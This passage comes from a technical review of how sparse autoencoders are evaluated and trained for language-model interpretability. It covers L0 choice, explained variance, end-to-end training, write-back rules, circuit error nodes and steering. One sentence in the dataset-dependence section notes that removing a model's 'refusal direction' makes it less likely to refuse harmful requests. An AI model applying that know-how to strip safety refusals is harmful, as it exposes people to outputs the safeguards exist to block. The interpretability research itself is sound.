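Training on squared error prefers the mixed direction, although it represents neither A nor B.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this effect with artificial activations built from known features. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest scores across a batch of inputs, so the average number of active features per input doesn't have to be a whole number. Their smallest test had five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One of the five tended to occur with each of the others.

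An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Another SAE started at this correct solution, but training with an L0 of 1.8 moved it away, and four of its features each absorbed part of the fifth, which tended to occur with them. When the correlations were negative, the four features absorbed a negative amount of the fifth instead. In a language model, this could put a negative trace of "Harry Potter" in a feature for French poetry because the two subjects rarely appear together.

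A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again recovered every feature. With an L0 of 18, some of the SAE's features were mixtures, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every feature was affected.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE from the true features, limited it to an L0 of 5 and compared it with the trained SAE on 100,000 samples. The true dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained dictionary, with its incorrect features, had an error of 2.73. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary, even though their features barely resembled the true ones. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, and at a low L0 such a plot would lead them to reject a method that had found the true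 features.

These artificial activations don't feed into any later layers, so the experiment doesn't measure behavior. A mixed dictionary might do less damage when spliced in, since its reconstructions are closer to the originals. It would cause harm when someone used a feature to explain or change an output. For instance, turning down the French poetry feature would also change how strongly the model represents Harry Potter.

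Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a suitable L0 without knowing the true features by measuring how strongly the dictionary's directions overlap with arbitrary activations. Most features are absent from any given input, so a direction that represents a single feature should usually have almost no overlap, while one that mixes several features overlaps whenever any of them is present. In the artificial data, the overlap was smallest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma 2 2B, this method chose the same L0 at which SAE features worked best for sparse probing, a test of how well a simple classifier can recognize a concept from a few features.

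They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. This conclusion depends on real activations resembling the artificial ones, which were exact sums of separate features. *SAEBench* (2025) also goes beyond comparing reconstruction at a given sparsity. It compares more than 200 SAEs on eight evaluations, which cover reconstruction, concept detection, interpretability and the separation of features.

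### Explained variance in models of different sizes

Explained variance can also mislead when the SAE design stays the same and the language model changes. The Pythia post, which is one researcher's work, compares the middle layers of Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M, using TopK SAEs with 32 times as many features as the activation has entries. The larger model's higher explained variance and its greater damage were both most pronounced at k = 8:

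| k | Explained variance, 410M minus 70M | Extra increase in loss for 410M, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.154 | 10.6 |
| 16 | +0.112 | 6.8 |
| 32 | +0.084 | 1.7 |
| 64 | +0.057 | 2.7 |
| 128 | +0.036 | 3.2 |
| 256 | +0.017 | 3.7 |

The last column gives each splice's increase in cross-entropy as a percentage of that model's original loss. At k = 8, for example, the loss rose by 66.0% in the smaller model and 76.5% in the larger one.

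The larger model's explained variance is high mostly because its activations vary so much. At k = 8, its squared error per token was almost four times the smaller model's (161.3 compared with 43.7), but the variance of its activations was about 18 times as large (4,131 compared with 227). Dividing error by variance gives an FVU of 0.04 for the larger model and 0.19 for the smaller one. Nearly all the variance in the larger model's middle layer lies along a single direction, so an SAE can get a low FVU by reconstructing that direction well. Relative to the length of the activation, the error was larger in the larger model, at 58% compared with 51%.

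The evidence that SAEs damage larger models more is weak. The researcher trained only one SAE for each setting, and the confidence intervals for the two models overlap at k = 8. Many features were also inactive after training on only 10 million tokens. When the researcher trained the k = 32 SAEs on 100 million tokens, about 94% of the features were active in each model, up from 62% and 50%. The loss then rose more in the smaller model (10%) than in the larger one (8%), reversing the earlier order. The post provides stronger evidence that explained variance isn't comparable between models than it does that SAEs work less well on larger ones.

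Longer training also helped at k = 8, which the researcher tested only on the smaller model. Training on 50 million tokens instead of 10 million raised explained variance from 0.81 to 0.86 and cut the increase in loss from 66% to 33%.

### Text unlike the training text

An SAE learns the directions that reduce its error on the training text, so it may lack features that matter in other text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid dependence on outside text by having each language model generate its own training text. They gave the model only the marker that begins a sequence, then trained TopK SAEs on the output. For comparison, they trained other SAEs on the Pile and FineWeb, two large collections of mostly web text. They then ran the models on five kinds of text with the SAEs spliced in and measured explained variance, squared error and the change in cross-entropy.

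The SAEs trained on FineWeb raised cross-entropy across the test texts significantly more than those trained on the models' own writing. The Pile SAEs did about as well as those trained on self-generated text, so training on outside text doesn't necessarily cause a larger rise. Cho and colleagues also trained each SAE twice from different random starting points and counted how many features the two runs shared. In four of five models, the FineWeb SAEs shared more features between runs than the SAEs trained on self-generated text, so finding the same features twice doesn't guarantee that the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions.

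Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, give figures for a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one L1 SAE on the Pile and another on chatbot conversations, with identical settings and 400 million tokens each, then tested both SAEs on both kinds of text:

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
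| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Conversations | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |
| Conversations | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |

On unfamiliar text, each SAE used more features than the SAE trained on that text and still reconstructed the activations less accurately. Explained variance was six or seven percentage points lower in both cases, but delta loss was 29% higher on conversations and 120% higher on the Pile. Similar drops in explained variance can therefore come with very different amounts of damage to the output, even for the same model and layer. The test was small, with one SAE per training set and 20 passages of 2,048 tokens for each measurement.

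Averages like these can also hide the loss of a particular behavior. Kissane and colleagues examined the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. One feature from the conversation SAE approximated the refusal direction better than 32 features from the Pile SAE. The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for a dictionary of about 32,000 features to include one for them.

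## Training the dictionary on the model's output

Training an SAE only to reconstruct activations doesn't account for which errors will change the model's output. Since 2024, researchers have tried several remedies. Most run the rest of the model during training, and one adjusts the model to suit the SAE.

### End-to-end SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped squared error from the loss altogether. At each training step, they ran the model twice on the same text, once as normal and once with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in at one layer. The loss compares the two sets of next-token probabilities:

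loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

Here y is the original model's output, ŷ is the spliced model's output, and the second term is the usual L1 penalty, weighted by φ. The model's own weights stay fixed. Braun and colleagues call an SAE trained this way an end-to-end SAE and an ordinary one a local SAE.

An SAE trained end-to-end can make large errors in directions that barely affect the output. It can also reproduce the right output by relying on parts of the activation that the model wasn't using. Suppose the later layers compute a score of 2x₁ + x₂ from an activation with two entries. The original activation (1, 0) and the reconstruction (0, 2) both give a score of 2, so the KL divergence is zero. But the squared error is 5, and the reconstruction's score comes entirely from the second entry, which contributed nothing to the original score.

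To discourage this, Braun and colleagues trained a second version that also compares activations at the later layers:

loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁ + β/(L − ℓ) × Σ ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖²

The sum runs over the layers k after the splice at layer ℓ, L is the number of layers, and β sets the weight of the new term. In the example, the residual stream would carry (0, 2) forward to a layer where the original model has (1, 0), so the new term would penalize the substitution. The loss still contains no squared error for layer ℓ.

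The main experiments used GPT-2 small and dictionaries of 46,080 features. This table compares SAEs with roughly similar sparsity, giving the delta loss with L0 in brackets:

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end with later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18) | 0.043 (19) | 0.039 (18) |
| 6 | 0.228 (43) | 0.099 (40) | 0.124 (37) |
| 10 | 0.202 (75) | 0.131 (62) | 0.144 (70) |

At layer 6, across L0 values from 50 to 300, both end-to-end versions had less than 45% of the local SAE's delta loss at the same L0. Neither enlarging the local SAE's dictionary by two thirds nor doubling its training text made a noticeable difference.

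Some of the advantage comes from how the SAEs treat one direction at layer 10. Activations vary more along this direction than along any other, mostly because the first token of a text has an extreme value there. At other positions, the exact value hardly affects the model's output. When Braun and colleagues replaced it with the value from an unrelated text, the KL divergence was only 0.01. The local SAE still reproduced the value accurately. In one cluster of features that point away from this direction, 593 came from the local SAE and two from the SAE trained on the output and later layers.

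End-to-end training is slower than local training because every step involves the language model. On a single GPU, an SAE for layer 6 took 11 hours and 20 minutes to train end to end, compared with 4 hours and 45 minutes locally. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues propose a related method in *Features that Make a Difference*. They keep a TopK-style SAE but use gradients, which measure how strongly activations affect the output, to help decide which features stay active. This is meant to keep features that have small values but a large influence on the output.

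### The right output by a different path

Any replacement for part of a network may reproduce that part's output accurately without using the same mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, raises this concern about transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input.

Braun and colleagues found the first evidence that an end-to-end SAE can make a model reach its predictions through different intermediate states. They compared three SAEs for layer 6 with similar delta losses, so the model's predictions were about equally good with each. At every later layer, activations were much further from the original ones with the plain end-to-end SAE than with the local SAE.

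Some of that distance is harmless. End-to-end reconstructions were very short, averaging 31% of the original activation's length at layer 6 and 15% at layer 10, while the local SAE's averaged over 90%. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each component uses it, a step called layer normalization, so a reconstruction can be far too short and still have nearly the right effect. Shortening does cause some distortion, because later components add their results at full size, and those results then count for more than they should. Rescaling the activations before comparing them greatly improved the end-to-end SAEs' scores, but they still ranked below the local SAE.

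Two local SAEs trained from different random starting points learned similar features, but two plain end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. If many dictionaries produce the same output, we can't tell from the output which of them, if any, matches the features the model uses.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in transcoders for a small four-layer language model. They matched each feature from one training run with the most similar feature from another and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means identical directions. Two kinds of transcoder scored 0.81 and 0.61 after training to match each layer's activations, but only 0.44 and 0.35 after training on the model's output. Output-trained transcoders were also less robust to differences between the training and evaluation procedures than the paper's own method,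 which breaks up the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the similarity scores matter, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

Lee and Heimersheim, who found that covariance-matched noise accounted for much of the extra damage from SAE errors, also tested end-to-end SAEs. For each token at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, they moved the activation in the direction of its reconstruction by distances from 0 to 101. Two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. The KL divergence rose with local SAEs much as it did with the matched noise, but with end-to-end SAEs it stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose sharply.

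End-to-end training should produce the low part of the curve, since it allows large errors that barely change the output. The sharp rise means that moving somewhat further in the same direction does change the output. This could be a sign of an unusual path through the model, but it might also happen because reconstructions are shorter than the original activations. Suppose an activation has a length of 80 and its reconstruction points the same way with a length of 25. Moving 55 units along the error direction reaches the reconstruction, and layer normalization removes most of the effect. Moving 85 units goes past zero, so the activation now points the opposite way. Nobody has yet distinguished between these explanations.

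Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along individual feature directions. In dictionaries with an L0 of about 30, plain end-to-end features had the weakest effects of the three types. Lee and Heimersheim had expected features from end-to-end SAEs to have the strongest effects, because training had selected them for their influence on the output. They tentatively suggest that the plain end-to-end features spread more evenly through activation space, which makes them more like random directions.

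However, a large reconstruction error doesn't prove that the path is wrong. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) kept only some of the neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct what remained. The result had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU. The remaining neurons are the model's own, so the poor reconstruction seems to come mostly from leaving out structure that doesn't affect the output, which is also the paper's conclusion.

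The best available reply to the objection is to train the SAE to match the later layers as well. Braun and colleagues' second version does this. In the late layers of GPT-2, its errors were almost as small as the local SAE's, and its features were similar across random starts. It kept most of the gain in delta loss and did at least as well as the local SAE on an automated test of how interpretable the features are.

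This limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Lee and Heimersheim found the same low start and sharp rise for SAEs trained to match later layers. The later-layer term also measures ordinary squared distance, so it brings back some pressure to reproduce things that don't matter. It helps less near the end of the network, where few layers remain to compare. At layer 10, the second version's reconstructions still had only about a third of the original length.

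*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a stricter form of matching for models in which sparse components replace part of every MLP. It runs the activation after each layer of one model through the remaining layers of the other, in both directions, and penalizes any change in the final output. The penalty is low only if each model can use the other's intermediate activations, which is harder to achieve than matching outputs alone.

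Delta loss is informative for a local SAE partly because the SAE wasn't trained to minimize it. When a dictionary is trained to minimize a closely related quantity, a low delta loss is weaker evidence that it has found the model's own features. Braun and colleagues reply that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance, so it makes sense to optimize for that directly. This is a good reason to use the output as a training target, but the evaluation then needs another measure, such as the error at later layers or behavior on tasks not used in training.

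### A short finetune after ordinary training

Researchers can normally run the language model only as far as the layer they need, then store the activations, shuffle them and reuse them for many SAEs. They can't do this with end-to-end training, so it takes more computation. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) estimates that training six SAEs end to end at a model's middle layer could take up to 48 times as much language-model computation as normal training. This estimate multiplies a factor of 4 for the extra passes through the model, 2 for running all the layers and 6 for repeating the work for each SAE.

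Karvonen's alternative is to train the SAE on squared error as usual and bring in the output only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss for this last stage is

loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL)

α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL

The weight α is recalculated for every batch. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4, then α is 500, and both weighted terms equal 200. The loss is their average, which is also 200, so the learning rate and any sparsity penalty from the first stage still suit the second. This balancing is needed because the two quantities differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer. Training must treat α as a constant when computing gradients, or the KL divergence would cancel out and leave only the squared error.

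The finetune removed 20% to 50% of the delta loss. Karvonen compared it with SAEs trained on both terms from the start, giving every SAE 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, the finetune matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features and took about half the time. With 20 active features it did worse, and the loss was still falling when training stopped.

In a separate test, Karvonen dropped the squared error from the finetune and trained on KL alone. Cross-entropy was almost the same, but the reconstructions were much less accurate. This is direct evidence that the output doesn't determine the reconstruction, and that keeping the squared error barely affects cross-entropy.

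The correction seems simple. Restricting the finetune to a very small class of weight changes (rank 2, explained below) still gave more than half of the improvement. Adding a small trainable component after the SAE gave about 60% of it, but adding one after the finetune helped very little. Karvonen concludes that these methods mostly fix the same error. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a narrower finetune that trains only the decoder, on about 20 million tokens with a fixed KL weight of 0.1. Because the encoder doesn't change, the same features stay active with the same values, and only their directions change.

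Karvonen evaluated the finetuned SAEs on SAEBench and found that better predictions did not reliably come with better features. ReLU SAEs improved at detecting concepts with a few features and at changing one fact about an entity without disturbing others, but got worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, with some scores improving and others getting worse.

Full end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower than the other SAEs on several of these tests, despite similar cross-entropy. Karvonen suggests two possible explanations. The end-to-end features may be worse, perhaps because training on whole passages rules out shuffling. Or they may be closer to what the model uses but too entangled to score well on these tests. If the first explanation is right, the short finetune is the better method and also needs less compute, because most of its training uses shuffled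 activations and squared error.

### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the SAE as it was and changed the language model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of finetuning that adds a small correction to each weight matrix W:

new output = Wx + ABx

A and B are narrow matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, a rank of 16 means training 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Chen and colleagues inserted the SAE and trained only these low-rank corrections, minimizing the KL divergence between the modified model's output and the original's.

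On Gemma Scope SAEs, adaptation with 15 million tokens of training text removed 30% to 55% of the delta loss, leaving between 0.01 and 0.17. On Gemma 2 2B, a TopK SAE with adaptation reached a cross-entropy of 2.59 in 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 79 hours to reach the same value. On Llama 3.2 1B, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower cross-entropy, but it needed more than 150 hours. Although adaptation reduced the average loss, it increased the loss on 37% of tokens.

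Whether the result still explains the original model depends on which layers change. With Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE, because changing earlier ones could have altered how many features were active. The SAE therefore received the same activations as before and produced the same features and reconstructions, so its dictionary explains the original activations no better or worse than it did. All of the improvement came from the later layers adapting to those reconstructions.

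The adapted layers receive only the reconstructions, so the information they used to recover 30% to 55% of the loss must have been in the reconstructions or predictable from them. That part of the damage came from later layers handling the reconstructions badly, not from lost information. The fix again looks simple, since adapting only the layer after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers.

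Chen and colleagues could also adapt the layers before the splice when they used TopK SAEs, because the number of active features in a TopK SAE is fixed. Adapting those layers can change the activations entering the SAE, so a feature may no longer respond to the same things as in the original model. An explanation based on such a feature describes the adapted model, and someone would have to check whether it also holds for the original.

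Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model will be unacceptable for some purposes, but argue that running a model on SAE reconstructions already changes its behavior, and that adaptation brings it back toward the original. They also looked for the alternative paths that worried Braun and colleagues, and found that activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's with adaptation than without it. Gemma 2 2B originally scored 49.3% on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions. Its score fell to 44.2% with the SAE, and adaptation raised it to 45.8%, recovering about a third of the lost accuracy.

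This is reasonable evidence that the adapted model approximates the original better than the ordinary spliced model does. That helps researchers who want to deploy or study a model that runs on SAE features. Someone auditing an existing model still has to check that each finding holds for the unmodified weights.

### Protecting linear readouts

In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) aims to preserve in an SAE's reconstructions whatever a linear readout could recover from the original activations, rather than the model's own output. A linear readout predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. Researchers use such readouts to test, for example, whether a model represents the sentiment of a text.

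Take n activations as the rows of a matrix X, and let y be a list of n target values, one for each activation. The predictions of the best linear readout are Ky, where

K = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and λ penalizes large weights in the readout. Fitting a new readout to the reconstructions gives a second matrix, K̂. The distortion for target y is ‖Ky − K̂y‖², the squared difference between the two sets of predictions. Training estimates this over random targets, so it needs no labels, and minimizes

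loss = α × normalized squared error + γ × relative distortion

The relative distortion is the distortion divided by the squared size of the original predictions. BatchTopK enforces sparsity, so there is no separate sparsity penalty.

The readout term gives low-variance directions more relative weight than squared error does. In a simplified case where compression must keep or drop whole directions, dropping one adds s to the squared error, where s is the sum of the squared activations along it, and (s / (s + nλ))² to the readout term. With nλ = 1, dropping directions with s = 100 and s = 4 adds 100 and 4 to the squared error, but 0.98 and 0.64 to the readout term. The directions rank in the same order on both measures, so any change in what a real SAE keeps must come from complications such as sparsity and overlapping features.

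The squared error has to stay in the loss because the model's later layers are fixed and can't adjust to a changed activation the way the readouts can. If every activation were rotated by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) became (−1, 3), new readouts would work perfectly and the distortion would be zero, but the later layers would receive the wrong value in every entry.

Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small. In each pair, one SAE was trained with the readout term and the other on squared error alone. Both had the same starting point and used the same 100 million tokens. The readout term reduced distortion by 10.6% to 11.4%, while squared error stayed almost the same or fell slightly. It also made each training step on stored activations take 21% longer. The SAE with the readout term did clearly better on about two thirds of random targets, and the ordinary one did clearly better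 on 9% to 10%.

Deshpande then spliced the SAEs into the unmodified model. The new SAEs did better on 2,048 passages of web text, where their KL divergence was 0.9% to 2.6% lower than that of their ordinary partners. They did worse on indirect-object identification. A typical prompt is "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", where the next word should be "Anna". The original model was right on 99.7% of such prompts. In all three pairs, accuracy was lower with the new SAE than with the ordinary one, by 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points.

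These losses are small and come from one layer of an old model. But they occurred in SAEs that had slightly better reconstruction and average output KL than the SAEs they were paired with. An SAE trained directly on output KL could have the same weakness, because its training loss is also an average over ordinary text, in which prompts of any one kind are rare.

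## Keeping or discarding the reconstruction error

End-to-end training and finetuning are meant to make the reconstruction error less harmful to the model. Researchers can also avoid the harm by leaving the error in the activation and changing only the part that the SAE's features account for. The model then keeps working, but its performance is no longer evidence that the dictionary is good.

### The two write-back rules

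Suppose an SAE encodes an activation x as the feature values z, and a researcher edits them to z′, for example by setting one feature to zero. Replacement write-back decodes the edited values and discards everything else:

x′ = Dz′ + b

Residual write-back decodes the values before and after the edit and adds the difference to the original activation:

x′ = x + Dz′ − Dz

The offset b cancels out. Whatever the edit, the two results differ by exactly the reconstruction error, x − x̂.

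With no edit, z′ equals z. Replacement then gives the reconstruction x̂, but residual write-back gives x + Dz − Dz = x, so the SAE has no effect on the model. The same would be true of a dictionary of random directions. Normal performance under residual write-back with no edit therefore doesn't show that the dictionary is complete.

For an example with an edit, take the activation (3, 1, 0.5) and a dictionary with two features, A along (1, 0, 0) and B along (0, 1, 0). The SAE gives A its correct value of 3 but shrinks B from 1 to 0.8, and it has no feature for the third entry. The error is therefore (0, 0.2, 0.5). Suppose the later layers compute the score x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃, and a researcher turns B off:

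| Activation written back | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1, 0.5) | 6 |
| Replacement, no edit | (3, 0.8, 0) | 3.8 |
| Replacement, B off | (3, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Residual, no edit | (3, 1, 0.5) | 6 |
| Residual, B off | (3, 0.2, 0.5) | 5.2 |

Turning B off lowers the score by 0.8 under both rules. But a researcher who used replacement and compared the result only with the original model would see a drop of 3, of which 2.2 comes from the lost error. Also running the unedited reconstruction lets the researcher measure the effect of the edit separately from the effect of losing the error. In a real network, these two effects may not simply add up, because later layers are not linear and the effect of an edit can depend on whether the error is present.

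One weakness of residual write-back is that it can leave behind part of the feature being removed. In the example, 0.2 of B remains after the edit because the SAE underestimated B. If a behavior persists after a researcher removes a feature this way, the feature may be irrelevant to the behavior, or the error may still carry the same information. Replacement removes these remnants, along with everything else the SAE missed.

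### Mean-pooled SAEs in robot policies

Grant and colleagues tried both rules on three robot policies, using mean-pooled SAEs, which average the vectors of all the action tokens before encoding them. They report one matched setting for each policy. In the table, the first two columns of results come from that setting, and the third is the average over the layers where they tested mean-pooled SAEs with replacement:

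| Policy | Replacement | Residual | Replacement, average | Untouched policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0% | 73.3% | 7.3% | 95.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 2.0% | 82.0% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| X-VLA | 3.3% | 100.0% | 80.4% | 95.2% |

The large recovery is hard to interpret without knowing which SAE edit these attempts used. Grant and colleagues describe the residual rule as adding the edit to the original activations, but neither their paper nor Action Atlas' *Setup & Tutorial*, the guide to their code, states what the edit was. If there was none, residual write-back left the original policy unchanged, so performance was bound to recover. That would fit the results for GR00T and X-VLA, which did about as well as they do unmodified. OpenVLA-OFT did clearly worse than usual, so something probably changed there, unless that setting was unusually hard or the attempts were few.

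There is a more informative possibility. The paper's introduction speaks of writing the reconstruction back as a residual, which could mean that the SAE's version of the average replaced the true average while each token kept its own difference from it:

new vector for a token = old vector + (reconstructed average − true average)

In that case the policies were running on a reconstruction, and their recovery would suggest that they had failed because pooling erased the differences between tokens.

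The matched settings are also atypical. X-VLA succeeded in 3.3% of attempts under replacement in this test, but in 80.4% on average across its layers, and the gap for GR00T is just as large. So on average, these two policies had no collapse for residual write-back to repair. Only OpenVLA-OFT fails almost everywhere with mean-pooled SAEs and replacement. π0.5, the policy with the best-known failure, has no result under the residual rule.

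The formulas for replacement and residual write-back give different results even for SAEs that encode each token separately. Grant and colleagues say the results will be the same because these SAEs involve no pooling, but the SAEs still make reconstruction errors, which replacement discards and residual write-back keeps. With such SAEs, X-VLA succeeded in only 50.6% of attempts under replacement, whereas residual write-back with no edit would return the original policy and its 95.2% success rate.

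### Error nodes in circuits

Researchers who trace how a model arrives at an output usually keep the error too, but account for it separately. They draw a circuit, a map of the parts of a network that produce some behavior and how those parts affect each other. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features in Pythia-70M. They wrote each activation as the sum of its active features, an offset and the reconstruction error, and gave the error its own node alongside the features.

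These parts add up to the original activation, so the model runs exactly as usual until someone changes a node. Without the error, Marks and colleagues would be measuring effects in a damaged model. To measure a node's effect, they take two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and run the model on the first with that node set to its value from the second. The effect is the change in how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". There are too many nodes to test one by one, so they estimate the effects from gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which keeps the error in the same way, had to score between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example.

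Marks and colleagues then checked how much of the behavior a circuit explains. They fixed every node outside the circuit at its average value and computed

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with all nodes fixed) / (full model's score − score with all nodes fixed)

If the full model scores 4.5, the model with everything fixed scores 0.5 and the circuit scores 2.5, faithfulness is 0.5. On subject-verb agreement tasks, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half.

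That comparison favors the features, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness any circuit could reach, even though SAE errors made up only 1% to 15% of activation variance. Removing the errors of attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025), which estimates effects by a different method, found the same pattern. The difference fits the residual stream's role as the only route to later layers.

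However, Marks and colleagues could eliminate the model's performance on these tasks by removing only a few feature nodes while leaving every error in place, so the errors alone were not enough to produce the behavior. The features they found mattered, but the model also needed information that those features lacked.

A circuit small enough for a person to read may explain much less of the model's behavior than a larger one. For one of the grammar tasks, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a node until 86 nodes remained, so that they could label each one by hand. That circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21.

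A circuit can omit error nodes while the reconstruction errors remain in the model's computation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for example, excludes reconstruction errors from one comparison of circuits but still removes features within the original language model. Such a circuit doesn't show how much of the model's behavior depends on the errors.

### Attribution graphs

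In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders instead of SAEs. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. When these reconstructions replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by choosing prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

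A replacement model whose predictions differ from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They add the reconstruction error back to every MLP output and hold that error, the attention patterns and the normalization factors constant. On that prompt, all of the corrected version's activations and outputs match the original model's exactly.

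The correction also makes a feature's raw score a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and errors. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. For example, a raw score of 10 might consist of 6 from earlier features, 1 from input tokens and 3 from errors.

The graph can't trace the 3 from error nodes any further back, because those nodes have no incoming edges. There is also no limit on how large their share can be. If a dictionary's features never activated, the error would be the entire MLP output. The corrected model would still match the original perfectly, but the graph would trace nothing through the MLPs. An exact match is therefore no better evidence for the dictionary here than it is under residual write-back with no edit. The dictionary should be judged by how much of the effect reaches the output through features.

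Holding the error constant can also make the graph's predictions about interventions wrong. Suppose an early feature has a value of 5, and a later activation is always twice that, or 10. The dictionary reconstructs 8 of it and leaves an error of 2. If a researcher turns the early feature off, the later activation falls to 0 in the real model but only to 2 in the corrected model, because the error stays at 2.

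Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, and compare the match to an approximation that is accurate only near one point. They test their graphs by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as predicted. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. In many of these tests, they flipped a feature to the negative of its value instead of setting it to zero. They discuss this choice in connection with the variance their features leave unexplained. If the error holds part of a concept, as it held 0.2 of B in the earlier example, zeroing the feature doesn't fully remove the concept.

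Error nodes are now a standard part of this work. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* computes their direct effects along with those of features and tokens. It may be possible to interpret them in part, since Engels and colleagues found that the outputs of earlier SAEs can explain some of a later SAE's error. They describe the large noise terms in current circuits as an obstacle to interpreting those circuits. Marks and colleagues found that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better, and suggest that this share could serve as a measure of an SAE's quality. Unlike variance, it depends on how the error affects the output.

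### Steering

The usual way to steer with an SAE is a form of residual write-back, even when nobody calls it that. Raising one feature by α changes the decoded activation by α times the feature's direction d, so the residual rule becomes

x′ = x + αd

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) steers this way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses the reverse operation to remove a feature, subtracting the feature's contribution from the activation and leaving the reconstruction error unchanged.

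Any harm from these methods must come from the edit, and it can be considerable. Duan added the directions of 300 features to each of four language models, one feature at a time, and recorded the changes in the model's output and in the features at a later layer. The same feature could push the output in different directions in different contexts, and it could disturb unrelated features. Statistics computed before steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles its neighbors' directions, partly predicted these effects. In GPT-2 small, the features that Duan's method rated as clean had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features. In the other three models, the method clearly improved only one of these two measures.

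Few studies measure both how much discarding the error hurts performance and how much the edit itself does in the same model. The robot results allow a rough comparison, because Grant and colleagues used replacement to test their reconstructions but the residual rule to remove features. The table shows how many percentage points task success fell in each case, with SAEs that encode every token separately. The ranges cover different sets of simulated tasks.

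| Policy | Error discarded, no edit | Error kept, features removed |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 44.6 | 1.3 to 2.6 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3.9 | 5.3 to 9.9 |
| SmolVLA | 0.1 | −0.8 to 17.7 |

In X-VLA, discarding the error did far more damage than removing features. In the other two policies, editing features usually did more damage than discarding the error. The gap was widest in π0.5, where discarding the error lowered performance by about 9 points, while multiplying features by −3 with the error kept lowered it by 84. These figures are averages over layers and features that don't match exactly, so they can't show precisely how much of the damage from any one edit comes from each source. But they do show that neither source is larger in every model. A researcher who steers with replacement needs to run the unedited reconstruction in the same model and at the same layer to know how much of the damage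 is due to steering.

### Falling back to the unedited model

The difference between the rules is especially clear in image classification. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) steered CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space. CLIP can classify an image without further training by finding the class name whose vector is closest to the image's. Their method, VS2, multiplies all of an image's active features by γ, decodes the change in the features, and adds λ times the result to the original vector. It then scales the sum to the original vector's length.

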